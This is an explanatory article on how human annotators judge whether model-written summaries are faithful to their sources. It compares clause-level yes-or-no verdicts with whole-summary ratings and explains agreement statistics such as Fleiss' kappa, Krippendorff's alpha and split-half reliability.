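# How people judge whether a model-written summary is faithful to its source: yes-or-no judgements and graded scales

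## What annotators are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

Language models write summaries of news articles, research papers, meetings and stories, and some of those summaries contain statements that the original text does not support. To find such statements, researchers ask people, called annotators, to check each summary against its source document (the text that the model summarised). Some annotators are crowdworkers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others are freelance editors or specialists in the subject. A summary is faithful if the source document supports what is in it. The literature also calls this factual consistency, and the two terms mean the same here.

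Researchers then treat the annotators' verdicts as the correct answers. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) used sentence-by-sentence verdicts both to compare nine language models as summarisers and to test automatic checkers, which are programs that score a summary without a human reader. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) points out that developers routinely rank such checkers by how well they agree with human labels, and that many training pipelines also use human-labelled data. If annotators pass summaries that are only mostly right, a checker can top the ranking by passing them too, and a model trained on the labels may learn to write such summaries. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) lists filtering training data, choosing among candidate summaries and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning as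 other uses of checkers, so a mistake in the human labels can also reach a model through a checker.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Factuality is a different property from faithfulness. A statement is factual if it is true in the world, whatever the source document contains. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the source is a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the FDA rejected the vaccine is both unfaithful and false. If a summary correctly named the vaccine's manufacturer but the article never did, that addition would be factual but unfaithful. If the reporter had mistakenly written 2017, a summary repeating that year would be faithful but false. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes the two properties by what one checks the text against.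 Annotators can judge faithfulness from the source document alone, but they have to look beyond it to judge factuality.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, and also divided unfaithful material by its origin. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information in the source. For example, one system called a candidate for mayor of London a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that is not in the source, and it can be true. Another system correctly gave 2016 as the year of an election that the article left undated.

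Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria out formally. Their material is answers to quiz-style questions, which they compare with short reference answers, but with a source document in place of the reference the definitions carry over to summaries. Break the text into claims, and then:

- the text is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support;
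- the text is factually incorrect if it contains at least one claim that contradicts the reference, or at least one claim that is specific enough to check and untrue.

A claim can lack support without contradicting anything, so the two criteria can give different results. They agree on a bare correct answer, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. They differ on a correct answer with a true elaboration that the reference lacks, which is a hallucination by the first criterion and harmless by the second. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. They also observe that cutting a text into smaller claims doesn't settle which standard the annotator should apply to each claim.

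Researchers who compare a summary with its source define that comparison slightly differently. Dai and colleagues compare the definitions in two well-known benchmarks. SummEval's definition also covers whether the summary reproduces all the facts accurately, while TRUE's excludes personal and social statements, so the same summary can pass under one definition and fail under the other.

### A working definition of an error

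Annotators need a more usable definition than "support". Several later experiments take theirs from *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022), which hired writers to summarise science fiction stories and then had people rate the correctness of human and machine summaries from 1 to 100. It counts a statement as a factual error if the statement conflicts with the story or is "not directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed by the ...". *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to evaluate long summaries, uses the same definition, with "source document" in place of "story". Its instructions for rating whole summaries add that a true fact counts as incorrect when the source never mentions it.

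The part about conflict adds little, because a coherent source never supports a statement that contradicts it. The three routes to support decide the hard cases. In the Ebola article, "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" entails that no Ebola vaccine had FDA approval in 2018. It heavily implies that the agency's reviewers thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether it also heavily implies that doctors were using the vaccine by the end of 2019, because "heavily" doesn't specify how strong the implication must be. More care therefore wouldn't remove all disagreement between annotators, since some of it comes from the definition.

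### Unit, scale and combining rule

Anyone designing an annotation protocol has to decide how much text annotators judge at a time, which answers they can give, and how to combine those answers into one score.

Annotators judge a summary unit, which may be the whole summary, a sentence, a clause, or an atomic claim (a statement of a single fact). Krishna and colleagues found the sentences in their summaries overloaded with information, so they split them at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. A protocol is fine-grained if annotators judge small units separately, and coarse if they give one verdict or rating to the whole summary.

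Annotators may choose between two answers, "supported" and "not supported", or among several categories. Lee and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each sentence and then, if the sentence had an error, for the type of error. Annotators may also rate a summary on a graded scale, such as 0 to 5, often called a Likert scale, or rank summaries against each other. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), Tang, Fabbri and colleagues had annotators pick the most and the least consistent summary from a set, a method called best-worst scaling. A ranking shows which summary is better, but not whether even the best one is faithful.

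For the combining rule, imagine a summary of the Ebola article with ten clauses. The article supports nine of them. In the tenth, the FDA rejects the vaccine. Write 1 for a supported clause and 0 for an unsupported one. Under the mean rule, which Krishna and colleagues use, the score is the share of supported units:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.9

Under the minimum rule, the summary's score is its lowest single verdict, here 0, so one unfaithful clause makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues call this the conjunctive rule and say that most benchmarks that give each summary a binary label assume it. A rater scoring the summary as a whole from 0 to 5 might give the same summary a 4.

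| What the annotator judges | Possible answers | Combining rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten clauses | Yes or no | Mean | 0.9 |
| Each of the ten clauses | Yes or no | Minimum | 0 |
| Each of four sentences containing the same ten clauses | Yes or no | Mean | 0.75 |
| Each of four sentences containing the same ten clauses | Yes or no | Minimum | 0 |
| The whole summary | 0 to 5 | None | Perhaps 4 |
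| The whole summary | Yes or no | Up to the rater | Yes or no |

The sentence rows use the same text and the same error as the clause rows. Larger units lower the mean score because one wrong clause makes the correct clauses in its sentence count as wrong too, so mean scores from studies with different units are not comparable. The mean rule also weights every unit equally. The summary would still score 0.9 if the wrong clause concerned the date of a press conference, and Krishna and colleagues name equal weighting as a limitation of their own method.

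The minimum rule has a different weakness, which is that a single annotator error can make a faithful summary fail. Suppose an annotator wrongly rejects 2% of supported clauses, each independently. A faithful summary of ten clauses will then fail the minimum rule about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), though its mean score will average 0.98.

In the last row of the table, each rater has to combine judgements of individual clauses into one answer, and nobody sees how they do it. A rater who answers "yes, faithful" may have missed an unfaithful clause, or may have noticed it and decided that nine faithful clauses out of ten were enough. Zhang and colleagues report evidence that such labels often follow the mean of the clause judgements more closely than the minimum.

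Most studies also combine answers across people. If three annotators check the ten clauses and only one catches the error about the rejected vaccine, a majority vote on each clause overrules that annotator and the summary scores 1. Averaging the three annotators' scores gives 0.97. Marking a clause as wrong if any annotator objects gives 0.9 under the mean rule and 0 under the minimum rule.

The choice between a binary and a graded scale is separate from the choice of how much text to judge at once, though in practice binary scales tend to go with small units and graded scales with large ones. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries, and found 24 with graded ratings of the whole summary and 4 with a yes or no per sentence. Other combinations are possible. Lee and colleagues list unit and scale in separate columns in their table of existing benchmarks,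 which includes SummEval, with graded ratings of whole summaries, and SummaC and AggreFact, with binary labels on whole summaries. Zhang and colleagues combined small units with graded answers by having language models judge each sentence and recording a confidence between 0 and 1. A study that compares yes-or-no verdicts on clauses with 0-to-5 ratings of whole summaries, as Krishna and colleagues did, changes both the unit and the scale, so a difference in the results could come from either.

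### Measures of agreement

Most summaries have no answer key, so researchers usually judge the quality of annotators' verdicts by inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different annotators give the same verdict on the same item. However, only 12 of the 44 papers in the survey by Krishna and colleagues report agreement. The experiments on faithfulness mainly use four agreement statistics, which are not interchangeable.

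**Standard deviation across annotators** suits numerical scores. It measures how far the annotators' scores for a summary spread around their average, so a lower value means closer agreement. Researchers convert every score to a scale of 0 to 100, compute the standard deviation for each summary, and average the results over all summaries. If three annotators judge each of the ten clauses and their scores for the summary are 90, 90 and 80, the standard deviation (dividing by three) is 4.7. If three annotators rate the whole summary 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, which convert to 60, 80 and 100, it is 16.3.

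The standard deviation of annotators' scores is a simple measure of agreement, but it can miss disagreements about individual clauses. If one annotator rejects only the third of ten clauses and another rejects only the seventh, both scores are 90 and the standard deviation is zero, even though the annotators disagree about both rejected clauses. Averaging the ten verdicts cancels these opposite disagreements. This can't happen with a single overall rating, so part of any advantage that fine-grained protocols show on this measure comes from the averaging itself.

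**Fleiss' kappa** applies to categories such as "supported" and "not supported". It extends Cohen's kappa, which is for exactly two annotators and is the easier one to work through. Both start from raw agreement, the share of items on which annotators coincide, and subtract what chance alone would produce. With Pₒ for observed and Pₑ for expected agreement,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and negative values are possible. Suppose that two annotators judge 100 clauses. Both answer "supported" on 90 and both answer "not supported" on 4. They split on the other 6, three in each direction. Raw agreement is 94%. Each annotator has answered "supported" 93 times and "not supported" 7 times, and two people answering at random with those frequencies would coincide on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87 of the clauses. So

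κ = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

That counts as "moderate" agreement on a widely used verbal scale, though James (2026) cautions in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, that not all researchers accept the thresholds.

With three or more annotators, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item. If three annotators all give the same verdict, the share is 1. If they split two against one, it is a third, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The observed agreement is the average of these shares over all items, and the expected agreement is calculated from how often each answer was given across all items. Every item must have the same number of annotations.

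**Krippendorff's alpha** is calculated from disagreement instead, as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On the 100 clauses, Dₒ is 0.06 and Dₑ is about 0.13, which gives 0.54 again. Alpha can be used with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and on a graded scale it can count near misses as smaller disagreements. For example, if disagreement is measured by the squared difference between two scores, a 4 and a 5 differ by 1, while a 0 and a 5 differ by 25.

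**Split-half reliability** measures how consistently annotators score models, whereas alpha and kappa measure agreement on single items. Tang and colleagues divide the annotations into two independent groups and correlate the two groups' results. A high correlation means that a second team of annotators would probably rank the summarising models in a similar order. The two teams could still disagree about particular summaries, because individual disagreements can average out over a hundred documents, and Tang and colleagues found high split-half values alongside low alphas. A correlation is also unaffected by a constant offset, so split-half reliability would still be perfect if the only difference between the groups were that one scored every model a full point lower.

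### Rare errors

In the worked example, the annotators agree on 94 of 100 clauses, but kappa is only 0.54 because errors are rare. Kappa changes with the mix of verdicts even if raw agreement stays at 94%. If the annotators agreed on "supported" for 47 clauses and "not supported" for another 47, chance agreement would drop to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.88. If all 94 shared verdicts were "supported", with the six disagreements unchanged, kappa would be −0.03.

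Real data sets reach that extreme. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. The agreement expected by chance was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011. *Exposía* (2026), which covers the assessment of academic writing, reports that a few disagreements can likewise push alpha below zero when a yes-or-no criterion rarely applies. One remedy is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to imbalanced labels. It gives 0.894 for the Bangla data and would give 0.93 for the 100 clauses above. Lee and colleagues chose it for the one task in their study where the labels were heavily imbalanced.

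The low kappa still reflects a real weakness in the annotators' agreement. In the worked example, ten clauses were rejected by at least one annotator, but only four of those were rejected by both. Most of the 94% agreement comes from clauses that both annotators accepted. A faithfulness check is meant to find unsupported clauses, and the annotators' agreement on those is mediocre. *BanTMedQA* reports AC1 and is careful not to claim high chance-corrected agreement.

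Kappa values are not directly comparable between data sets with different error rates. Two annotators working independently might each catch 80% of unsupported clauses and wrongly reject 3% of supported ones. If half of all clauses are unsupported, they will agree on 81% of clauses, with a kappa of 0.61. If a better summariser reduces the share of unsupported clauses to 5%, the same annotators, with the same skill, will agree on 93%, but kappa will fall to 0.44. A lower kappa on a newer model's output is therefore weak evidence that the annotators did worse.

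### Agreement and correctness

None of these statistics measures whether a verdict is correct. If three annotators all skim past the clause about the rejected vaccine, they agree perfectly on the wrong verdict. James distinguishes reliability, the consistency with which people apply a scheme, from validity, whether the scheme captures what it should. Oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, as can time pressure that pushes everyone towards the same superficial reading. Low agreement may mean that the text supports two readings.

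In work by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators labelled the same 300 answers for factual correctness and reached a kappa of 0.81, which is strong agreement. If someone reused those labels to measure faithfulness, they would be reliable but wrong wherever an answer adds something true that the reference lacks.

To test validity, researchers need items with known answers, which they usually get by planting errors. When Krishna and colleagues recruited freelancers, they altered half of the clauses in a screening test by inserting negations or swapping names, and hired the six of nine candidates who judged at least 85% of the clauses correctly. Such a test measures how well people detect the kinds of errors that were planted, and a swapped name is probably easier to catch than a clause that overstates what the source implies.

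## Clause-by-clause yes-or-no judgements compared with whole-summary ratings

In a study published in 2023, Krishna and colleagues had some annotators answer yes or no about each clause of a summary, and others give each of the same summaries a single rating. The models that wrote the summaries are now very dated. One of them, BART, could take in only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Wang and colleagues, who generated the BART summaries, had to give it only the first fifth of stories that were about 5,200 tokens long.

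Before running the experiment, Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested summarisation models on datasets with long summaries (at least 150 words on average). In 73% of the papers, nobody evaluated long summaries by hand. People evaluated only short summaries in 17 of these papers, and the other 101 had no human evaluation. In 37 of the remaining 44 papers, people judged the whole summary at once, either by rating it (24 papers) or by picking the better of two summaries (13 papers). In six others, people judged smaller units such as sentences. Krishna and colleagues found no paper that justified the choice.

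Readers of those 44 papers can also rarely check the judgements. Thirty-three had several annotators per summary, but only nine include the instructions or the interface, and only two include the raw annotations. Krishna and colleagues contacted researchers who had collected ratings of PubMed summaries. The researchers said they had lost access to the data or could not share it for compliance reasons, so Krishna and colleagues had to collect their own.

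### The two sets of instructions

In the clause protocol, annotators saw a source document and its summary with one span highlighted. They answered yes if the source supported all the facts in the span, and no if any of it contradicted the source or was missing from it. A clause with one correct fact and one wrong fact therefore gets a no. The instructions came with three examples from a science fiction story about a man named Retief:

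- "Retief is not Lemuel's cousin." In the story, Lemuel looks at Retief and says that he is no cousin of his. The answer is yes.
- "Lemuel knocks down Retief." In the story, Retief punches Lemuel twice and knocks him out. The answer is no.
- "Potter and his team do not trust the Embassy." In the passage shown, Potter apologises for mistaking a boat for someone else's. The answer is no, because the passage has nothing to do with the claim.

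An annotator can settle the first two from one passage, as long as they accept what Lemuel says. The third is harder in practice than in the example, because one irrelevant passage doesn't rule out support elsewhere in the story. A careful annotator has to search the rest of the story before answering no.

None of the examples is a borderline case, and the instructions don't say how to judge doubtful ones. Because annotators can only answer yes or no, two who have the same doubts about a clause can give opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues included a rule for doubtful cases in a prompt for language models that judge single summary sentences: "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful".

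For the whole-summary protocol, raters of the PubMed summaries gave each one a "correctness" score from 0 to 5. (That makes six points, though Krishna and colleagues call it a 5-point scale.) The suggested workflow took 35 minutes for three summaries of the same document:

1. Spend 15 minutes reading the source document.
2. Spend 5 minutes reading and rating each of the three summaries.
3. Spend the last 5 minutes comparing the three ratings and adjusting them if necessary.

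At that pace, 30 summaries take about six hours. The last step makes the ratings partly comparative, because a rater who clearly preferred one summary to another would move the two scores apart.

On the rating scale, a 0 meant that "most or all" of the summary was wrong or irrelevant, a 5 meant that "most or all" of it was correct, and the points in between had no description. A rater who noticed one false clause among twenty could therefore give a 5 and still follow the instructions. The two protocols also treat partly correct statements differently. The rating instructions include an example summary that dates Albert Szent-Györgyi's Nobel Prize to 1955 when the source gives 1937. Krishna and colleagues labelled it partially correct, but under the clause protocol the judgement would be no.

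### The summaries and the annotators

The experiment covered 120 summaries from two datasets. SQuALITY consists of science fiction stories, and its summaries came from BART, from a version of BART that first retrieves relevant sentences from the story (BART-DPR), and from human writers. PubMed consists of biomedical articles. Its summaries came from the models LongT5 and BigBird-PEGASUS, and the articles' own abstracts served as the human-written summaries. The PubMed models copied heavily, with 87% of the two-word sequences in LongT5's summaries also appearing in the source, compared with 54% for the abstracts. Krishna and colleagues therefore stopped the models from copying any run of six words in half of the generated summaries, which reduced copying to about the level of the abstracts.

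Crowdworkers were unsuitable for checking the clauses. On the screening test with planted errors, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records were right only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, were right about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

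Three people judged each summary under each protocol, but each protocol had a different group of three, and the rating scales for SQuALITY and PubMed differed.

| Summaries | Protocol | Possible answers | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | Each clause | Yes or no | Freelancers with backgrounds mostly in English, writing or education |
| SQuALITY | Whole summary | 1 to 100 | Freelancers who had also written summaries for the dataset |
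| PubMed | Each clause | Yes or no | Three of the SQuALITY clause annotators, with experience of reading biomedical articles |
| PubMed | Whole summary | 0 to 5 | Three new freelancers, two of them with PhDs in biomedical fields |

Wang and colleagues had already collected the SQuALITY ratings. Krishna and colleagues hired new people to rate the PubMed summaries because they worried that checking clauses might have influenced the people who had done it.

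### Results

Written as a formula, the mean rule that Krishna and colleagues applied to the clause verdicts is:

F(summary) = (1 / |C|) × Σ F(c), summed over every clause c in C

C is the set of clauses in the summary, |C| is the number of clauses, and F(c) is 1 if clause c gets a yes and 0 if it gets a no. The table gives the average standard deviation across the three annotators, with all scores on a 100-point scale.

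| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause judgements |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Clause judgements had the smaller spread in every row, but the gap ranged from 11.7 points on SQuALITY to 2.4 on the PubMed summaries written by models that couldn't copy long runs of text. Reworded clauses leave more room for disagreement than clauses copied word for word, which are easy to verify.

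The clause judgements also gave narrower confidence intervals. To compute these, Krishna and colleagues repeatedly drew three scores at random, with replacement, from the three annotators' scores for each summary and recalculated the results. On PubMed, the intervals for the correlation between human scores and automatic metrics were about 0.15 wide with clause judgements and 0.35 with ratings. Because the procedure resamples only the annotators, these intervals follow from the spreads in the table and are not independent evidence. They also leave out the uncertainty that comes from having only 120 summaries.

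Both protocols ranked the systems in the same order. On SQuALITY, human writers came first, then BART-DPR, then BART. On PubMed with copying limited, human writers came first, then LongT5, then BigBird-PEGASUS. This agreement is reassuring, but the test was not demanding. In the ratings Wang and colleagues had collected, mean correctness scores were 94.1 for human writers, 45.4 for BART-DPR and 34.8 for BART, and almost any sensible protocol would detect the gap of nearly 50 points between human writers and BART-DPR.

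### How much of the difference is arithmetic

Averaging many verdicts narrows the spread by itself, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that an annotator gets each clause wrong with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Over 20 clauses, the standard deviation of that annotator's score for a summary is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points out of 100. (Measured across only three annotators, it would usually come out a little lower.) That is close to the 6.8 points for SQuALITY, though this imaginary annotator misjudges two clauses in every summary. Twenty is a realistic number of clauses. Krishna and colleagues count two or three in a typical 24-word news summary, and the summaries in their own datasets average more than 200 words.

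The spread can also be estimated from how often the real annotators agreed about clauses. On SQuALITY, all three gave the same verdict on 82% of clauses, so a randomly chosen pair agreed on 88%. Two people would agree that often if each made independent errors on 6.4% of clauses, and over 20 clauses that error rate produces a spread of 5.5 points. On PubMed, where all three agreed on 74% of clauses, the same reasoning gives 6.6 points. The observed spreads of 6.8 and 7.3 points are only slightly higher, so fairly good agreement about clauses, combined with averaging, is enough to explain them.

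The rating scale, by contrast, makes small disagreements look large, because one step on a 0-to-5 scale is worth 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a summary a 4 and the third gives it a 5, the standard deviation is 9.4 points, or 11.5 if the formula divides by two instead of three. The average for PubMed was 11.8, so the PubMed raters typically differed by about one step, even though they look much less consistent than the clause annotators.

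Averaging helps anyone who needs a stable score for each summary. But a smaller spread doesn't show that people find it easier to answer yes or no about a clause than to rate a whole summary, or that they miss fewer errors when they judge clauses.

Agreement on individual clauses is better evidence, because the judgements haven't been averaged. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for SQuALITY and 0.53 for PubMed. Some of the difference arises because the PubMed verdicts were more lopsided. The published figures imply that about three quarters of them were the same answer, compared with fewer than 70% for SQuALITY. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement is always 50% when there are two possible answers, gives a narrower gap, with 0.76 for SQuALITY and 0.65 for PubMed. Even so, annotators disagreed on 26% of PubMed clauses, or about five in a summary of 20 clauses. Krishna and colleagues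 don't report a kappa or an alpha for the whole-summary ratings, so the two methods can't be compared on these measures.

### Other differences between the protocols

Besides unit size and scale, the two protocols differ in several less obvious ways.

Different people did the clause judgements and the whole-summary ratings. On PubMed, two of the three whole-summary raters had biomedical PhDs, while the clause annotators were writers and editors by background. It isn't clear how this would affect the results. Specialists might agree with each other more because they understand the articles, or less because they notice more and weigh it differently.

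Raters had more to consider on SQuALITY, where Wang and colleagues asked them to score correctness, coverage and overall quality together on a 1-to-100 scale, and to choose numbers that matched their order of preference among the summaries. One rater could follow that last instruction by scoring three summaries 90, 50 and 40, and another by scoring them 95, 30 and 10. They agree on the order, but the difference in their scores still counts as disagreement in the table. This may be part of the reason ratings spread so much more on SQuALITY (18.5) than on PubMed (11.8).

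The annotators who judged clauses also saw highlighted source passages as hints, an aid that Krishna and colleagues tested separately. The two questions differed slightly, because the rating instructions allowed a top score for a mostly correct summary.

### Changing only the size of the unit

A cleaner test keeps the raters and the scale the same and changes only how much text they judge at a time. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *CQA-Eval* with answers to medical questions. They collected three answers to each of 100 questions from real patients, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six other physicians, in two groups of three, rated the answers both as wholes and sentence by sentence, on the same five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". They alternated between the two tasks so that neither always came first. The physicians compared each answer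 with current medical knowledge instead of a source document, so the study tested factual correctness rather than faithfulness.

Bologna and colleagues merged the five points into three for the analysis. Randolph's kappa for correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for sentences, or about 83% and 93% raw agreement. When they applied a version of the minimum rule, under which one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect, kappa was 0.88, or about 94% raw agreement. Averaging can't explain this last result, because the rule reduces each physician's sentence ratings to a single yes or no per answer.

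Leniency may also explain why the sentence ratings were more consistent. The physicians approved almost every sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average correctness score for physician-written answers was 0.99 when they judged sentences and 0.78 when they judged whole answers. People who approve nearly everything have few chances to disagree, and Randolph's kappa doesn't correct for that. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the whole-answer ratings were less fair. Physicians wrote shorter answers than the models did, and raters may have marked the physicians' answers down for lack of detail even though the question was about correctness. But some mistakes, such as dosages that conflict across two sentences, are easier to miss when judging one sentence at a time.

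The choice of unit also changed the ranking. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' answers ranked last on correctness, behind those from Llama (0.93) and GPT-4 (0.92). When they judged single sentences, the physicians ranked first, just ahead of GPT-4 (0.98) and Llama (0.93). Krishna and colleagues saw no reversal, but the systems they compared were much further apart in quality. Current summarisers are often close in quality, so the medical result is probably the better guide to how comparisons between them turn out.

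The physicians agreed less, however, about relevance to the patient's question when they rated sentences (kappa of about 0.3) than when they rated whole answers (0.71). A sentence of background may look irrelevant alone but useful in context. Faithfulness is more like correctness than relevance, since an annotator can usually compare one statement with the source. Bologna and colleagues make the same argument.

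*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how unit size changes the labels even if the judgements stay the same. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and used a language model to split each one into smaller claims, three on average. Crowdworkers compared each claim with the web pages that Wikipedia cited and labelled the claim supported, partially supported or not supported. The researchers then derived each full sentence's label from its claims' labels, without asking anyone to label the sentence directly. A sentence was supported if all its claims were, not supported if none of them had any support, and partially supported otherwise.

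| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
| Full sentence | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |

The share of partially supported items triples from small claims to sentences, although no annotator changed a verdict. If partial support counted as failure, 44% of the small claims and 67% of the sentences would fail. Both figures are higher than for Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues filtered out easy cases. A yes-or-no question therefore suits small claims better, because it loses less information on them than on long sentences, which are often only partly supported.

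It is unclear whether people agree more about clauses than about sentences when they answer yes or no about both. Lee and colleagues had people judge sentences in summaries of documents from the same two datasets. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 for SQuALITY and 0.42 for PubMed, compared with kappas of 0.74 and 0.53 for clauses. The difference fits the idea that sentences are harder to judge, but it could also come from Lee and colleagues' use of crowdworkers, who saw a model's verdict before answering, or from their use of newer summarisers or texts selected for provoking errors.

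### Changing only the scale

Researchers can also keep the unit fixed and vary the number of possible answers. For *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators checked 100 AI-written claims against the passages they cited. Choosing among four verdicts, including "partial" and "contradicted", they agreed on 91 claims, with a kappa of 0.74. Merging every verdict except "supported" into one category raised agreement slightly, to 94 claims and a kappa of 0.81. Six of the nine original disagreements were therefore about whether the claim was fully supported, and the other three were about what was wrong with it.

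*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which AI systems answered questions and cited a source passage for their sentences. Human judges and GPT-4o each labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs as full, partial or no support, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The organisers kept these labels and weights the following year, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

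The human judges and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the pairs. If partial support and no support are merged, the published figures give agreement of about 74%, and kappa rises from about 0.34 to 0.47. Merging partial with full support instead gives agreement of about 75%, but kappa rises only to 0.37. Much of the disagreement was about partial support, which GPT-4o chose for 36% of the pairs and the human judges for 25%. Agreement between two people may differ from this agreement between people and a model.

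The human labels in this dataset also had problems that changing the scale would not fix. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge 537 pairs on which the human judges and GPT-4o had disagreed. For the pairs that the human judges had labelled without seeing GPT-4o's answer, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the human judges 31%. Some of the original judges had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, even though they only had to check one sentence against one short passage.

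In both datasets, the two-way verdicts come from merging finer labels after annotation. Merging can never reduce raw agreement, because two people who chose the same label still agree afterwards. But it can't show how annotators would have answered with only two options. Two people who would both have chosen "partial" for a sentence with a slightly wrong date might have disagreed if they had to answer yes or no.

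Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoided this problem by having the same people rate the same items on each scale. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items, including 25 news summaries, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, waiting at least about a week before rescoring the same material. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if most of the variation in scores comes from differences between items rather than between raters. For the summaries, it was 0.930 on the 0–5 scale, 0.943 on the 0–10 scale and 0.963 on the 0–100 scale.

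Those numbers are high because they describe the average of all twelve raters. For a single rater, they would be roughly 0.53, 0.58 and 0.68. Longer scales apparently did no harm, and they may have helped for summaries, although 25 summaries are too few to be sure. This makes it less likely that the 1-to-100 scale alone caused the wide spread of ratings on SQuALITY. However, the students scored overall quality, with factual consistency as one of four criteria, and Li and colleagues didn't include a yes-or-no condition.

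None of these teams asked the same people to judge both clauses and whole summaries, once with yes or no and once on a graded scale, so their results cannot fully separate the two factors. Their findings suggest that using smaller units makes judgements of correctness more consistent, and that removing middle categories adds some agreement but loses information about mixed cases. It is still unknown how much each factor contributed to the gap that Krishna and colleagues measured.

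### Judging only some of the clauses

Rating smaller units takes more time. In the medical study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians needed 460 seconds to rate six sentences from an answer and 239 seconds to rate the whole answer. They also found rating sentences harder, although they were no more or less confident in their ratings.

One way to save time is to judge only a random sample of the clauses. Krishna and colleagues simulated this by keeping a random part of each annotator's existing verdicts. They compared the partial scores with the full ones using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two sets of scores put a pair of items in the same order. With half the clauses, tau was between 0.78 and 0.89. Ignoring ties, that means the partial scores ordered about 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries the same way as the full scores. The standard deviation across annotators rose by 30% to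 40%.

The correlation is slightly inflated because the full scores include the same judgements as the partial ones. It also helped that each annotator judged a different random half, since three random halves together cover about 88% of the clauses on average. But annotators' scores can then differ even if they agree about every clause. In a summary with four unsupported clauses out of 20, one annotator's half might contain one of them and another's three, giving scores of 90 and 70. When annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, the clause scores on PubMed varied more than the whole-summary ratings did.

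Bologna and colleagues got a similar result. Ratings from three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with ratings from six, and the time per answer fell to about as long as rating the whole answer takes.

Sampling works best when errors are common. If a summary has one unsupported clause out of 20, an annotator who judges half of the clauses has a 50% chance of missing it, and there is a one in eight chance that all three annotators will. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged the problem but replied that the systems of the time made plenty of errors. That reply is less convincing for newer models. In 2024, Lee and colleagues described the newest models' hallucinations as subtle and less common, and deliberately searched for texts that would provoke them. A sample of clauses can still give a reasonable average over many summaries by a good model, but it is a poor way to check whether a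 particular summary is free of errors.

### Trivial and grave errors

Because the mean rule weights all clauses equally, a 20-clause summary of a drug trial scores 95 whether its only error is giving the wrong start year for the trial or saying that the drug reduced deaths when it increased them.

Weights would separate the two cases:

F(summary) = Σ w(c) × F(c) / Σ w(c)

where w(c) is the importance of clause c. If the clause about deaths has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 1, the total weight is 24. The summary with the wrong year then scores 23/24, or 96, and the one with the wrong result scores 19/24, or 79.

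Weighting clauses equally also rewards padding. A 20-clause summary with two errors scores 90. If the model adds 20 correct but obvious statements, the score rises to 95, even though both errors remain. Copying can also raise scores. Before Krishna and colleagues limited copying on PubMed, LongT5 scored higher than the human-written abstracts. They attribute this to how much text LongT5 had copied from the articles.

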